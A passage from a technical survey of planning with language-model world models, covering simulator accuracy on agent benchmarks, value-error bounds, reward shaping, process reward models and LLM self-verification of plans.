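| Environment | Exact one-step predictions | Success in the real environment | Success of replayed plans | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
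| ScienceWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

Multiplying one-step accuracies does not predict how often plans succeed in TextWorld. Ten steps at 70.6% accuracy would give a success rate of about 3%, but 91.6% of the replayed plans succeeded. One reason is that exact matching counts a correct description in different words as an error. The WebShop model had higher one-step accuracy than the TextWorld model but far lower consistency, so exact matching ranked the two models in the wrong order for consistency.

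Training improved accuracy a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the models given only three examples in the prompt, predicted 77% of ALFWorld transitions exactly. The near-perfect scores on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld were also partly due to the world model receiving a full description of the initial state, including things the agent couldn't see. This removed much of the uncertainty described in the previous section.

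The consistency ratio compares total successes, so it can be near 1 even when replays and real attempts succeeded on different tasks. It also doesn't show how often plans that succeeded inside the model failed when replayed. GPT-4o-mini won every TextWorld game in the simulation, but only 69% of those plans worked when replayed.

In WebShop, the main difficulty was predicting search results, which depend on a catalogue the model can't see. Starting the simulation with real search results raised GPT-4o's ratio from 0.56 to almost 1. Weak agents caused a different problem by taking odd actions that rarely appeared in GPT-4o's recorded runs. In ScienceWorld, training on runs from four different agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81.

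An imperfect model of the environment can still be useful for checking an action that the agent can't undo. In WebShop, buying an item ends the task. When GPT-4-turbo could simulate the purchase up to twice before buying, its success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%. With up to 50 simulations, it rose only to 25.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which already succeeded 61% of the time, gained only one percentage point from two simulations.

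### Training for better predictions

Ordinary training raises the probability of each token in the recorded next state. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) added reinforcement learning with a reward for correct predictions. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger model's answers on ByteSized32-State-Prediction, then applied GRPO.

| Model | State unchanged | State changed | Overall |
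|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

The small model nearly matched GPT-4 overall, but most of its improvement came from recognising when nothing changes. It remained well behind on actions that change the state, and correct predictions about those are more useful to a planner. GPT-4's 51.6% comes from the version of the test in which it predicted only the differences between states. It did better, at 59.9%, when it wrote out the full state.

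Wu and colleagues also trained a model to predict changes to web pages. Reinforcement learning raised its F1 score from 49.9% to 65.1%. This score combines the share of predicted changes that are correct with the share of real changes that the model finds. The better predictions helped an agent that used the model to compare possible actions, but the share of tasks it completed rose only from 12.1% to 14.3%.

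The broadest measurement from 2026 is AgentWorldBench, introduced in the Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld*. It has 2,170 test cases from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, software repositories, phones and web search. A language model compares each prediction with the real observation and rates it on five criteria, among them factual accuracy and consistency. The final score is the average rating converted to a scale out of 100, not the percentage of correct predictions.

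The team's own largest model scored 58.7, followed by GPT-5.4 with 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 57.8. Scores varied much more between domains. The best score was 70.1 for tool calls and 68.5 for software engineering, but only 37.8 for web search, which depends on changing facts that no model has fully learned. These results date from June 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

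The Qwen team argues that the main reason to simulate an existing environment is control rather than lower cost. A designer can tell the simulator that the disk will fill up halfway through an installation, or that a search will return only part of the answer. Agents can then train on situations that rarely occur in the real environment.

### From prediction errors to value errors

How much accuracy a planner needs depends on how prediction errors affect values. The simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh, answers this. Let P be the true transition function and P̂ the model's version. Take any policy π, and let Vπ be its true value and V̂π its value in the model. If the reward depends only on the state and action, and the model has it right, then

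Vπ(s₀) − V̂π(s₀) = γ/(1 − γ) · E[ Σₛ′ ( P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a) ) · Vπ(s′) ]

E averages over the states and actions that π goes through in the model, starting from s₀, and weights earlier steps more heavily. Jamieson's slides give the same equation in matrix form, for action values.

The sum inside the brackets is the difference between the next state's average true value under the real probabilities and under the model's. This difference is the error that a single prediction adds. Errors from all steps add up, but discounting limits the total to the equivalent of 1/(1 − γ) steps, or ten steps when γ is 0.9.

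Suppose the model never puts more than a share ε of the probability on the wrong next states, and all values lie between 0 and Vmax. Then

| Vπ(s₀) − V̂π(s₀) | ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · ε · Vmax

If each reward is between 0 and 1, Vmax is at most 1/(1 − γ), and the bound becomes γε/(1 − γ)². With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9 and the highest possible value is 10. With the same error and γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 and the highest possible value is 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. UC Santa Barbara's lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes II* derive a similar bound by multiplying the largest transition error by the largest value.

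The blocks problem has a smaller bound because the hand receives only one reward. That reward depends on the next state, so the term γVπ(s′) becomes r + γVπ(s′). This sum never exceeds 1, so the bound is ε/(1 − γ), or 0.1 for a one-percent error. The actual error can be much smaller. Suppose each of the six predictions in the shortest plan has a one-percent chance of ending in a state from which the goal can't be reached. The plan's value under the model is then 0.9⁵ × 0.99⁶, or 0.556, instead of 0.590. At GPT-4's old error rate of 40%, the bound would be 4, which is useless because no value in this problem exceeds 1.

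Kearns and Singh also show how many steps a planner has to simulate. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, it can stop after 70 steps and lose at most 0.01 in value.

These bounds apply to one fixed policy. A planner that chooses the policy that scores best in the model can lose up to twice as much value, because it may undervalue the truly best policy and overvalue the one it chooses. Search also tends to favour options that are overvalued in the model.

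The equation also shows that a prediction error affects the result only if it changes the average value of the next state. Suppose the hand stacks B on A, but the model predicts that B ends up on the table. Both states are four actions from the goal and worth 0.729, so the planner's estimate is still correct. Whether the error matters later depends on how the agent uses the prediction. An agent that looks at the blocks after each action will recover, but one that carries out a complete imagined plan will try to pick B up from the table and fail.

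### Scoring predictions by their effects

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, score a predicted state by whether it would lead an agent to the same next action. They start from a recorded run, which contains the real next state and the action that followed it. A separate language model with fixed weights calculates how likely that action is after the real state and after the predicted one. The score is

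R = −| ℓ_predicted − ℓ_real |

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the action's tokens. Suppose the tokens of "click the blue shirt" have an average log-probability of −0.7 after the real page. If the predicted page lacks an unrelated hat, this might fall to −0.8, giving a score of −0.1. If the predicted page lacks the shirt, it might fall to −3, giving −2.3.

Huang and colleagues compared this score with others by removing either irrelevant content or the target object from real states. A useful score should be higher when only irrelevant content is missing than when the target object is missing.

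| Score | Irrelevant content missing | Target missing |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour consistency, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.763 | 0.100 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.466 | 0.824 |
| Word overlap | 0.803 | 0.961 |
| Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) | 0.859 | 0.974 |

Exact match gave both a score of zero. All the other scores except behaviour consistency ranked the two in the wrong order, because removing the target deletes less text.

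Huang and colleagues then used the new score to continue training the world models from *From Word to World*. They measured the share of tasks solved by an agent in the real environment that it also solved with a plan made in the world model. This measure corrects the weakness of the earlier ratio because it compares the same tasks. In WebShop, the share rose from 34.5% to 48.3% with the small agent Qwen3-8B and from 76.0% to 84.0% with GPT-4o, while exact-match accuracy rose only from 79.05% to 79.19%.

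The overall pattern is stronger evidence than any individual gain. Qwen3-8B solved only 29 of the 200 real WebShop tasks, so its improvement amounts to four tasks. But across 16 combinations of agent, environment and base model, the new training improved the result 13 times and never made it worse. It also made the simulator less lenient. In TextWorld, the share of tasks that a very weak agent solved only in the simulation fell from 42.5% to 9.5%.

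The method checks only the recorded action, so a predicted page could keep that action equally likely and still make a worse one look attractive.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measure relevance directly. They use a grid in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The state consists of 12 numbers. Six matter for the task, such as the agent's position and whether it has the key, and six describe distractions that affect neither the reward nor the relevant part of the state. Their decision-relevant prediction error is

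E[ (1/H) Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ ( ŝₜⱼ − sₜⱼ )² ]

where sₜⱼ is the true value of number j at step t, ŝₜⱼ is the prediction and H is ten steps. The weight wⱼ depends on how much changing that number alone would change the optimal value, so the distractions have a weight of zero. Setting all the weights equal gives the ordinary total error.

The researchers built 48 models by adding different amounts of noise to the two groups of numbers, and gave every model to the same planner. Two of these models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The one with most of its noise on the distractions reached the goal 97% of the time, while the one with noise on the relevant numbers reached it 37% of the time. Across the 48 models and seven trained networks, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with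 higher success.

Part of this result follows from the design, because the planner uses only the relevant numbers and noise on the others can't affect it. In a more informative second task, a previously irrelevant colour determines which of two cells is the goal and which is a hazard. Noise on the colour reduced one model's success rate from 97% to 82%. Another model, whose noise was still irrelevant, stayed at 97% even though its total error was slightly higher. The same model can therefore be good enough for one task and not for another.

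Decision-relevant error worked much less well for the trained networks. A network that learned only the relevant numbers had the lowest such error but reached the goal only 4% of the time, because its simulations drifted into states unlike its training data. Another network learned from random moves, which rarely include picking up the key. It failed to predict that the agent would be carrying the key after picking it up, so the door never opened in its simulations, and the agent never reached the goal. Its average errors were still small, because an average over many steps can hide an error on one rare transition, even when every successful plan needs that transition.

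### Better agents without better predictions

Many developers also train agents to predict observations, hoping the agents will then choose better actions. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the predictions have to be correct to help. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, rewarding one for predictions that resembled the true next observation, another for predictions that resembled a real observation from a different transition, and a third at random. The table gives results on ALFWorld when the prompt listed the allowed actions.

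| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched observations made the predictions much worse than no training, but kept most of the improvement in success. All the trained agents considered more alternatives in their reasoning and spent less time repeating themselves. These habits seem to account for most of the benefit, and correct targets for a few more points in a single attempt. Without the list of actions, the agent trained on true observations did worse than the other two.

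The experiment shows that an agent's improvement after world-model training isn't evidence that its world model improved. It doesn't show that a planner can work with a wrong model, because these agents didn't use their predictions to search. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) chooses training targets by asking the agent what it understands about the environment and what it is still unsure of. Training on these targets gave better results than training to predict the next observation, although all the trained models came from the Qwen family.

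### Programs as world models

A language model can also write the transition rules once, as a program that then simulates the transitions. In *Thought of Search*, Katz and colleagues (2024) have the language model write a goal test and a successor function, which lists every state that one action can reach. An ordinary search algorithm then runs both functions without calling the language model again. On four kinds of problem, including Blocksworld and Game of 24, this method solved every test problem with only a few model calls.

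For the three blocks, the successor function needs a few lines to encode the four actions and their conditions. A breadth-first search, which tries all plans of one action, then all plans of two, and so on, finds the six-action plan after examining at most 22 states. It can also show when no plan exists, which a search among sampled suggestions can't do.

These guarantees depend on the program being correct. Suppose the language model omits from the program the rule that the hand can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. The search then finds a four-action plan: pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B. The program still records C as being on A, so the result is a circular tower. It passes the goal test if the test checks only for A on B and B on C. The program makes this error every time, so running it again won't help. But a single real attempt to lift A with C on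 top would expose the error, and a person can find the missing rule by reading the code, whereas a language model's weights contain no comparable line to correct.

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how later work extended the idea. In Code World Models, Lehrach and colleagues have a language model turn the written rules of a game into a Python program, which MCTS can search. Other systems generate whole websites or tool environments as programs, so that a computer can check every transition. The similarly named Code World Model is instead a language model with 32 billion parameters that learned to predict what programs output.

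Programs are less exact when a system has to infer the rules from observations. *PatchWorld* (2026) builds such programs for seven agent environments and tests them on simulations in which each prediction becomes the input for the next. After five steps, its predictions scored 0.58 out of 1 on word overlap, compared with 0.57 and 0.51 for two earlier methods. The programs need no model calls during planning, but they are far less exact than a blocks simulator. As with WebShop, word overlap doesn't measure how often the errors would change a plan.

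*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* recommends programs where fixed rules can be written as code, as in games, software tools and many user interfaces. It recommends language models where the result depends on broad knowledge of the world, as with everyday common sense or unfamiliar websites. A person's reply to a message is another example, since no short list of rules determines it.

Sometimes a program implements the exact rules but takes too long to run. An agent that develops machine-learning software could test every idea by training a model, but each test may take hours. *MLE-World* (2026) instead trains a language model to predict what the training program will print, including whether it will crash. Its training data includes failed runs because a language model that has seen only successful runs is least accurate on faulty code, where accuracy matters most for the search.

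A single system can also combine several sources. In an online shop, the basket and the total price follow fixed rules, so a program can calculate them exactly. The search results depend on the catalogue, so the agent can get them by searching the real site, which does no harm. The language model then only has to predict what neither source covers, such as whether a product will suit the customer.

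## Where the reward comes from

A planner that can predict the next state still needs a way to tell good states from bad ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as an MDP whose reward function is missing, so developers have to build one from data. A reward is easier to define for the blocks problem, because a one-line goal test can check the finished tower. But the test gives the same result for every unfinished state, and only one of the 142 six-action sequences passes it. Planners therefore use other scores to guide the search, and papers call most of these scores rewards.

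### Three quantities with one name

The word "reward" covers at least three quantities:

- The task's own success criterion tests the result, for example whether A is on B and B is on C. For written plans, researchers often use VAL, a program that checks whether the rules allow every action and whether the final state meets the goal. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses VAL as a source of reward in training.
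- An immediate reward, r(s, a, s′), belongs to a single step.
- A value estimates all the reward still to come.

On the shortest plan for the three blocks, the immediate rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The values of the same six actions are 0.59, 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A planner can add up the immediate rewards because each is received separately, but it should not add up the values, because all six are forecasts of the same final reward.

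The six values add up to 4.69. If the hand first picks up B and puts it back, then carries out the same plan, the two extra actions have values of 0.48 and 0.53. The sum rises to 5.70, although the true return falls from 0.59 to 0.48. Every further repetition adds another 1.01. Even with discounting, the eight-action plan scores higher than the six-action one, 3.83 to 3.54. The evaluator in this example is perfect, so the error comes entirely from adding the values.

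A value should enter the total only once, where the search stops looking ahead. After two correct actions, the planner has received no reward and the current state has a value of 0.729. The total is 0 + 0 + 0.9² × 0.729, or about 0.59, which is the true value of the start state.

Some systems mix the three quantities on purpose. Wei and colleagues describe AlphaLLM, which scores a node with a weighted sum of a value, a score for the step and a score for the outcome. Such a sum may rank nodes well, but it no longer estimates the return. Wei and colleagues also point out that a reward used in training changes the model's weights and so affects later tasks, while a reward used in search only guides the work on one problem.

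### Four signals in RAP

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning (RAP). One language model proposes actions, predicts their results and helps score them, while MCTS compares possible futures. RAP uses different combinations of four reward signals for different tasks.

| Signal | How RAP calculates it | What a high score indicates |
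|---|---|---|
| Action likelihood | The log probability of the action's text, given the current state and some worked examples | The model would probably write this action |
| Confidence | The share of sampled answers to a sub-question that match the most common answer | The model usually gives the same answer |
| Self-evaluation | The probability of "Yes" after a question such as "Is this reasoning step correct?" | The model would probably approve the step |
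| Task heuristic | In Blocksworld, a reward that grows with the number of goal conditions met, and a very large one for meeting them all | The state resembles the goal |

The log probabilities of the actions add up to the log probability of the whole plan, so a planner that maximises the sum finds the plan the model is most likely to write, which may not reach the goal. Suppose the model gives "pick up B" a probability of 0.7 at the start and "unstack C from A" 0.3, and then gives 0.9 to each of the next five actions in either plan. The sums are −0.88 and −1.73, so the planner chooses to pick up B, although no six-action plan that starts this way can succeed. Log probabilities are also never positive, so extra actions can't raise the sum, and if the planner may stop at any point, stopping immediately maximises it. Because this reward is additive, the planner can solve the Bellman equation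 exactly, but the resulting plan may still fail to reach the goal.

Hao and colleagues found action likelihood more reliable near the goal. They also expect it to work better when actions are short and follow a fixed pattern, as in Blocksworld. In mathematics, a step is a sentence with no fixed form, and its probability depends partly on unimportant word choices.

Confidence measures agreement among samples, not accuracy. If nine of ten samples repeat the same mistake, the score is 0.9. A trivial sub-question, such as how many blocks there are, would score close to 1 without helping to reach the answer. For mathematics, RAP therefore combines confidence with the model's own evaluation of whether the sub-question is helpful. It raises the two scores to powers that add up to 1 and multiplies them, so a very low score on either one lowers the result.

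Hao and colleagues tested several combinations on Blocksworld.

| Action likelihood | Task heuristic | Self-evaluation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 91% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 88% |
| Yes | No | No | 46% |
| No | Yes | No | 21% |
| No | No | Yes | 14% |
| No | No | No | 2% |

Likelihood and the heuristic work much better together than either does alone. But Hao and colleagues include the large reward for reaching the goal in the heuristic, so the table doesn't separate the benefit of partial credit from that of an ordinary goal test. Self-evaluation is weak here, and they suggest this is because judging a block move still requires several steps of reasoning.

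The ranking was different for mathematics. On 300 GSM8K problems with one search iteration, confidence alone solved 35.0%, adding action likelihood raised this to 37.3%, and adding self-evaluation instead raised it to 41.0%. After ten iterations the figures were 44.7%, 42.3% and 45.0%, so adding likelihood slightly lowered accuracy, and adding self-evaluation solved only one more problem than confidence alone. These experiments used early Llama models, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current ones.

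### How counting goals buries A

At the start of the blocks problem, neither goal condition holds. A planner that looks two actions ahead and counts satisfied goal conditions will pick up B and stack it on C, because no other pair of actions satisfies a condition. As the first section showed, this buries A and leaves the goal eight actions away instead of six.

Looking further ahead doesn't necessarily help if the planner's reward after every action is the number of conditions met. The shortest plan collects 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, for a total of 4. A ten-action plan that stacks B too early, takes the tower apart and then builds it properly collects 5. The planner can collect even more by putting B on C with A free, then picking A up and putting it down forever, collecting 1 each time. RAP's large reward for meeting all the conditions outweighs these gains if the search finds a complete plan.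 In one of the paper's Blocksworld examples, RAP makes the same kind of mistake in its first iterations, satisfying one condition in a way that blocks another, and then finds a better path.

Reinforcement learning has a well-known case of the same failure. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment in which the designers rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In Klassen's simplified version, every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move in the right direction gives an extra 3. One move forward and one back then yield 2 − 1 = 1, so circling for long enough gives a higher total reward than reaching the goal.

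### When extra reward is harmless

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the kind of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer first gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent gains a state's potential as extra reward when it enters the state and loses it when it leaves. Over n steps, the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted extra reward adds up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Every plan starts in the same state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for all of them. If the state where the task stops has a potential of 0, the first term is 0, and every plan receives the same total extra reward.

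Klassen's slides give the proof in terms of action values. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation and rearranging gives the Bellman equation for the new reward, with the solution

Q∗new(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The same relation holds for the value of any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

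In the blocks problem, suppose the potential is 0.5 for each satisfied condition and 0 at the goal. Stacking B on C too early earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and taking B off again earns −0.5. Discounted back to the start, these are 0.405 and −0.405, so the mistake brings no net gain. The extra reward doesn't change the value of either complete plan, which is 0.39 for the ten-action plan and 0.59 for the six-action plan.

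Shaping protects the planner from a bad heuristic only if the search follows each plan to its end. A search that stops after two actions has received the 0.405 but not the later deduction that cancels it, so it will still bury A. Cutting the search off at depth n leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) in the total, which has the same effect as using Φ to estimate the value of the last state. For a fixed horizon, the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* subtract the last potential from the final reward. This restores the guarantee, but in a search with a depth limit it also removes all the heuristic's guidance.

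A better potential would count B on C only when C is on the table. Klassen describes a similar design for a grid where an agent must collect numbered flags in order. The potential depends on how many flags the agent has collected, and each flag collected is real progress because the order is fixed.

The ideal potential is Φ = V∗, which gives the best action in every state an expected reward of 0 and every worse action a negative one. At the start of the blocks problem, unstacking C earns 0.9 × 0.656 − 0.590 = 0, while picking up B earns 0.9 × 0.531 − 0.590 = −0.11. An agent could then choose correctly by looking one step ahead. A designer who wants to add up value estimates along a path should add up their changes instead, to avoid counting the same success several times.

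Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this extra reward makes the same updates as one that starts with Φ as its estimates of the action values. Shaping therefore gives an agent a first guess that experience can correct.

Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, can make a worse policy look best in some MDP. Such a change may still be harmless in a particular MDP. For example, an extra penalty for picking up B at the start of the blocks problem would not affect the best policy, which never takes that action there.

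### Why averaging breaks the Bellman equation

For mathematics and logic, RAP doesn't add up its rewards. It gives an action the highest average reward of any path that begins with it:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = max avg(rₜ, rₜ₊₁, …, r_l)

The maximum is over possible futures, and l is the last step. Hao and colleagues chose this rule to account for path length. Their scores for these tasks lie between 0 and 1, so a sum would favour long chains of reasoning simply because they have more steps.

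An average removes that bias but creates a different problem. Suppose the first step has a reward of 0.1, and the search can then choose between two continuations.

| Continuation | Average alone | Average including the first 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

When rewards are averaged from the second step onwards, the short continuation scores higher. When they are averaged from the first step, the long one scores higher because it spreads the low first reward over more steps. If the first reward were above 0.5, the short continuation would score higher in both cases. The best continuation therefore depends on what the planner has already received, which violates Bellman's principle of optimality. When rewards are summed, the long continuation scores higher whatever the first reward was.

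The Bellman equation calculates the value of a state from the value of the next one. This no longer works, because a planner that kept only the best continuation from the second step would discard the path with the highest overall average. RAP calculates the average of each path separately from each starting point, so it can still record 0.55 for the first action. But at the second step, the continuation that gives only 0.45 overall scores higher. As with the football coach in the first section, a designer can repair the model by enlarging the state, in this case to include the total reward and the number of steps so far. The planner would then receive the average once, at the end.

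The rule also rewards padding. The score of a path whose only step scored 0.7 rises to 0.825 if the model adds an obvious step scored 0.95. Hao and colleagues got good results with the rule, so it may be a useful heuristic, but its output isn't a value in the MDP sense.

### Process and outcome reward models

Developers can train an evaluator instead of prompting a general model for scores. An outcome reward model is trained on answers labeled right or wrong and scores a complete answer. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. In the standard version, which *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses as a baseline, a marker follows each step, and the step's score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" at the marker.

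What a PRM's score means depends on the labels it learned from.

| Label for a step | Source | What the trained score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A person or a language model judges the step | Whether the step is right |
| Monte Carlo estimate | A language model finishes the solution several times from that step | The chance that this model will finish correctly |
| Final outcome | Every step receives the result of the complete answer | The chance of success for the model that wrote the answers |

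*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the first kind of model "correctness-based" and models trained on Monte Carlo estimates "value-based". A model trained on the outcome labels in the last row also learns a value, even though nobody has judged any step. If 30% of the answers that begin in a certain way are correct, the prediction with the smallest squared error for that beginning is 0.3. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) notes that training on outcome labels needs less data than Monte Carlo estimation but gives less accurate values.

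A step's correctness and its value can easily differ. Picking up B at the start of the blocks problem is legal, and a good planner can still recover from it, but it wastes two actions. In a proof, a true statement can be irrelevant. A value describes the position after a step, not the step itself, so a good step from a hopeless position still gets a low value. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) therefore classifies steps by how much the score changes from the end of one step to the end of the next, which is the shaping reward with γ = 1.

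The best-known set of human labels, PRM800k, marks steps in mathematical solutions as good, neutral or bad. Pisano and Navigli point out in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) that annotators only had to agree with reference labels more than 75% of the time. Another data set, Math-Shepherd, uses Monte Carlo estimates instead of human labels.

Monte Carlo labels depend on the ability of the model that completes the solutions. *SCAN* (2025) describes a common rule that marks a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. If the model completes the solution from a correct step only one time in ten, all eight of eight attempts fail 43% of the time, and the step is labeled wrong. If the model repairs a wrong step one time in ten, at least one of eight attempts succeeds 57% of the time, and the step is labeled correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*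 (2026) presents a method meant to correct this second error, which becomes more likely as models get better at revising their own work.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that Monte Carlo labels produced worse PRMs than labels from people or from a language model acting as a judge. It addressed this by labeling data with both automatic methods and keeping only the data on which they agreed.

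### How accurate are the trained evaluators?

Pisano and Navigli generated reward labels with a classical planner. An action gets 0 if the rules forbid it, 0.25 if it makes the goal unreachable, 0.5 if the best continuation has to return to an earlier state, 0.75 if it is otherwise suboptimal, and 1 if it belongs to a shortest plan. At the start of the blocks problem, "pick up A" gets 0, "pick up B" gets 0.5 and "unstack C from A" gets 1. The data set has almost a million steps from 11 planning domains.

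These labels can rank the actions in a single state, but a planner should not add them up. Picking up B and putting it back would earn 0.5 + 1, so the wasteful eight-action plan would total 7.5, more than the shortest plan's 6.

The table compares several process reward models (PRMs), trained with and without the planning data, on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions. Each score is the harmonic mean of how often the PRM finds the first error in a faulty solution and how often it accepts a correct one, so a PRM that accepts everything gets 0.

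| PRM | ProcessBench, before | ProcessBench, after | Planning steps, before | Planning steps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Math-Shepherd labels | 30.4 | 44.0 | 2.9 | 89.3 |
| Qwen, PRM800k labels | 60.6 | 62.9 | 54.6 | 90.8 |
| Llama, PRM800k labels | 46.9 | 49.3 | 50.2 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an existing PRM | 73.5 | 73.6 | 44.0 | 92.1 |

PRMs trained only on mathematics judged plans poorly. One public model, Skywork-PRM-7B, scored 0 on the planning steps because it never marked a correct sequence as correct. Training on planning steps raised scores greatly, partly because the test uses the same fixed sentence templates as the training data. But the trained PRMs also scored between 79 and 90 on a domain that Pisano and Navigli had left out of training, so they learned more than the individual puzzles.

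The averages obscure a tendency to accept faulty solutions. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, the PRM with Math-Shepherd labels accepted 96.7% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 4.0% of the faulty ones. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports the same tendency in a language model used as a judge, which was worse at finding errors than at recognising correct solutions and detected errors less reliably on harder problems.

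In *MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical process reward model (PRM) flagged 83.8% of the faulty steps but also many correct ones, and its overall score was only 56.1%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the strongest model in the table before the planning data was added, scored 55.5 on the mathematics in a mixed benchmark called MR-Ben, but 23.5 on medicine and 19.0 on logic. A PRM's accuracy in one domain is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy in another. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers agents that use tools, a perfect judge choosing among eight attempts would succeed on 77.4% of tasks, well above every practical method tested. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) suggests using agreement among different language models instead, which needs no step labels and can outperform a PRM.

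### Can a model check its own plan?

Many systems skip the separate evaluator and ask the planning model to judge its own work. The usual argument is that checking a solution should be easier than finding one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubted that this argument applies to language models. They argued that if a model mostly retrieves text resembling its training data, the computational difficulty of a problem has little effect on how well the model handles it.

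GPT-4 proposed a solution, criticised it and tried again for up to 15 rounds, on 100 problems of each kind. In a second version of the experiment, the criticism came instead from a sound verifier, a program that always judges solutions correctly. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and conditions.

| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program reports the first error | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepts | Correct solutions GPT-4 rejects |
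|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

Self-criticism made the results worse in every domain except Blocksworld. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct solution and replaced it with a worse one. This is hard to see from overall accuracy, because GPT-4 judged 79.6% of the Mystery Blocksworld plans correctly. But 397 of the 500 plans were wrong, so rejecting all of them would have been right 79.4% of the time. Even in Blocksworld, 64 of the 195 plans it accepted were wrong.

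Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of repeated attempts comes from having a sound verifier, and that the content of the criticism matters little. On three of the four problems, asking GPT-4 the same question up to 25 times and letting the program pick out a correct answer worked about as well as giving feedback. Blocksworld is again an exception, with a success rate of 60% when the program only reported that a plan was wrong and 87% when it named the first error. A newer paper on repairing plans, *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), found that specific feedback from outside the model only occasionally fixed a plan that was nearly right.

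*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for self-evaluation. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, self-critique raised success on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks from 49.8% to 85.5%. Taking a majority vote of five critiques raised it to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% the model reached with VAL as the critic. On Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4's success had fallen to zero, success rose from 22.3% to 37.8%.

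The critique prompt contained the rules of the domain and told the model to find each action's preconditions, check whether they hold, and write down the resulting state. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the prompt one after another to see which mattered. They used problems with three to seven blocks, on which a first attempt succeeded about 56% of the time.

| Critique prompt | Success after ten rounds of critique |
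|---|---|
| Complete | 79.5% |
| Without the rules of the domain | 74.4% |
| Also without the three instructions | 64.0% |
| Also without the request to verify each action | 57.5% |

Nearly all the benefit disappeared when the prompt only asked the model in general terms to evaluate the plan. The successful prompt has the model follow the plan one state at a time, as VAL does. It therefore relies on the model's ability to predict transitions, which may explain why it works so much better than RAP's approach of asking whether a step is correct. RAP reads off a single probability without letting the model work through the consequences first.

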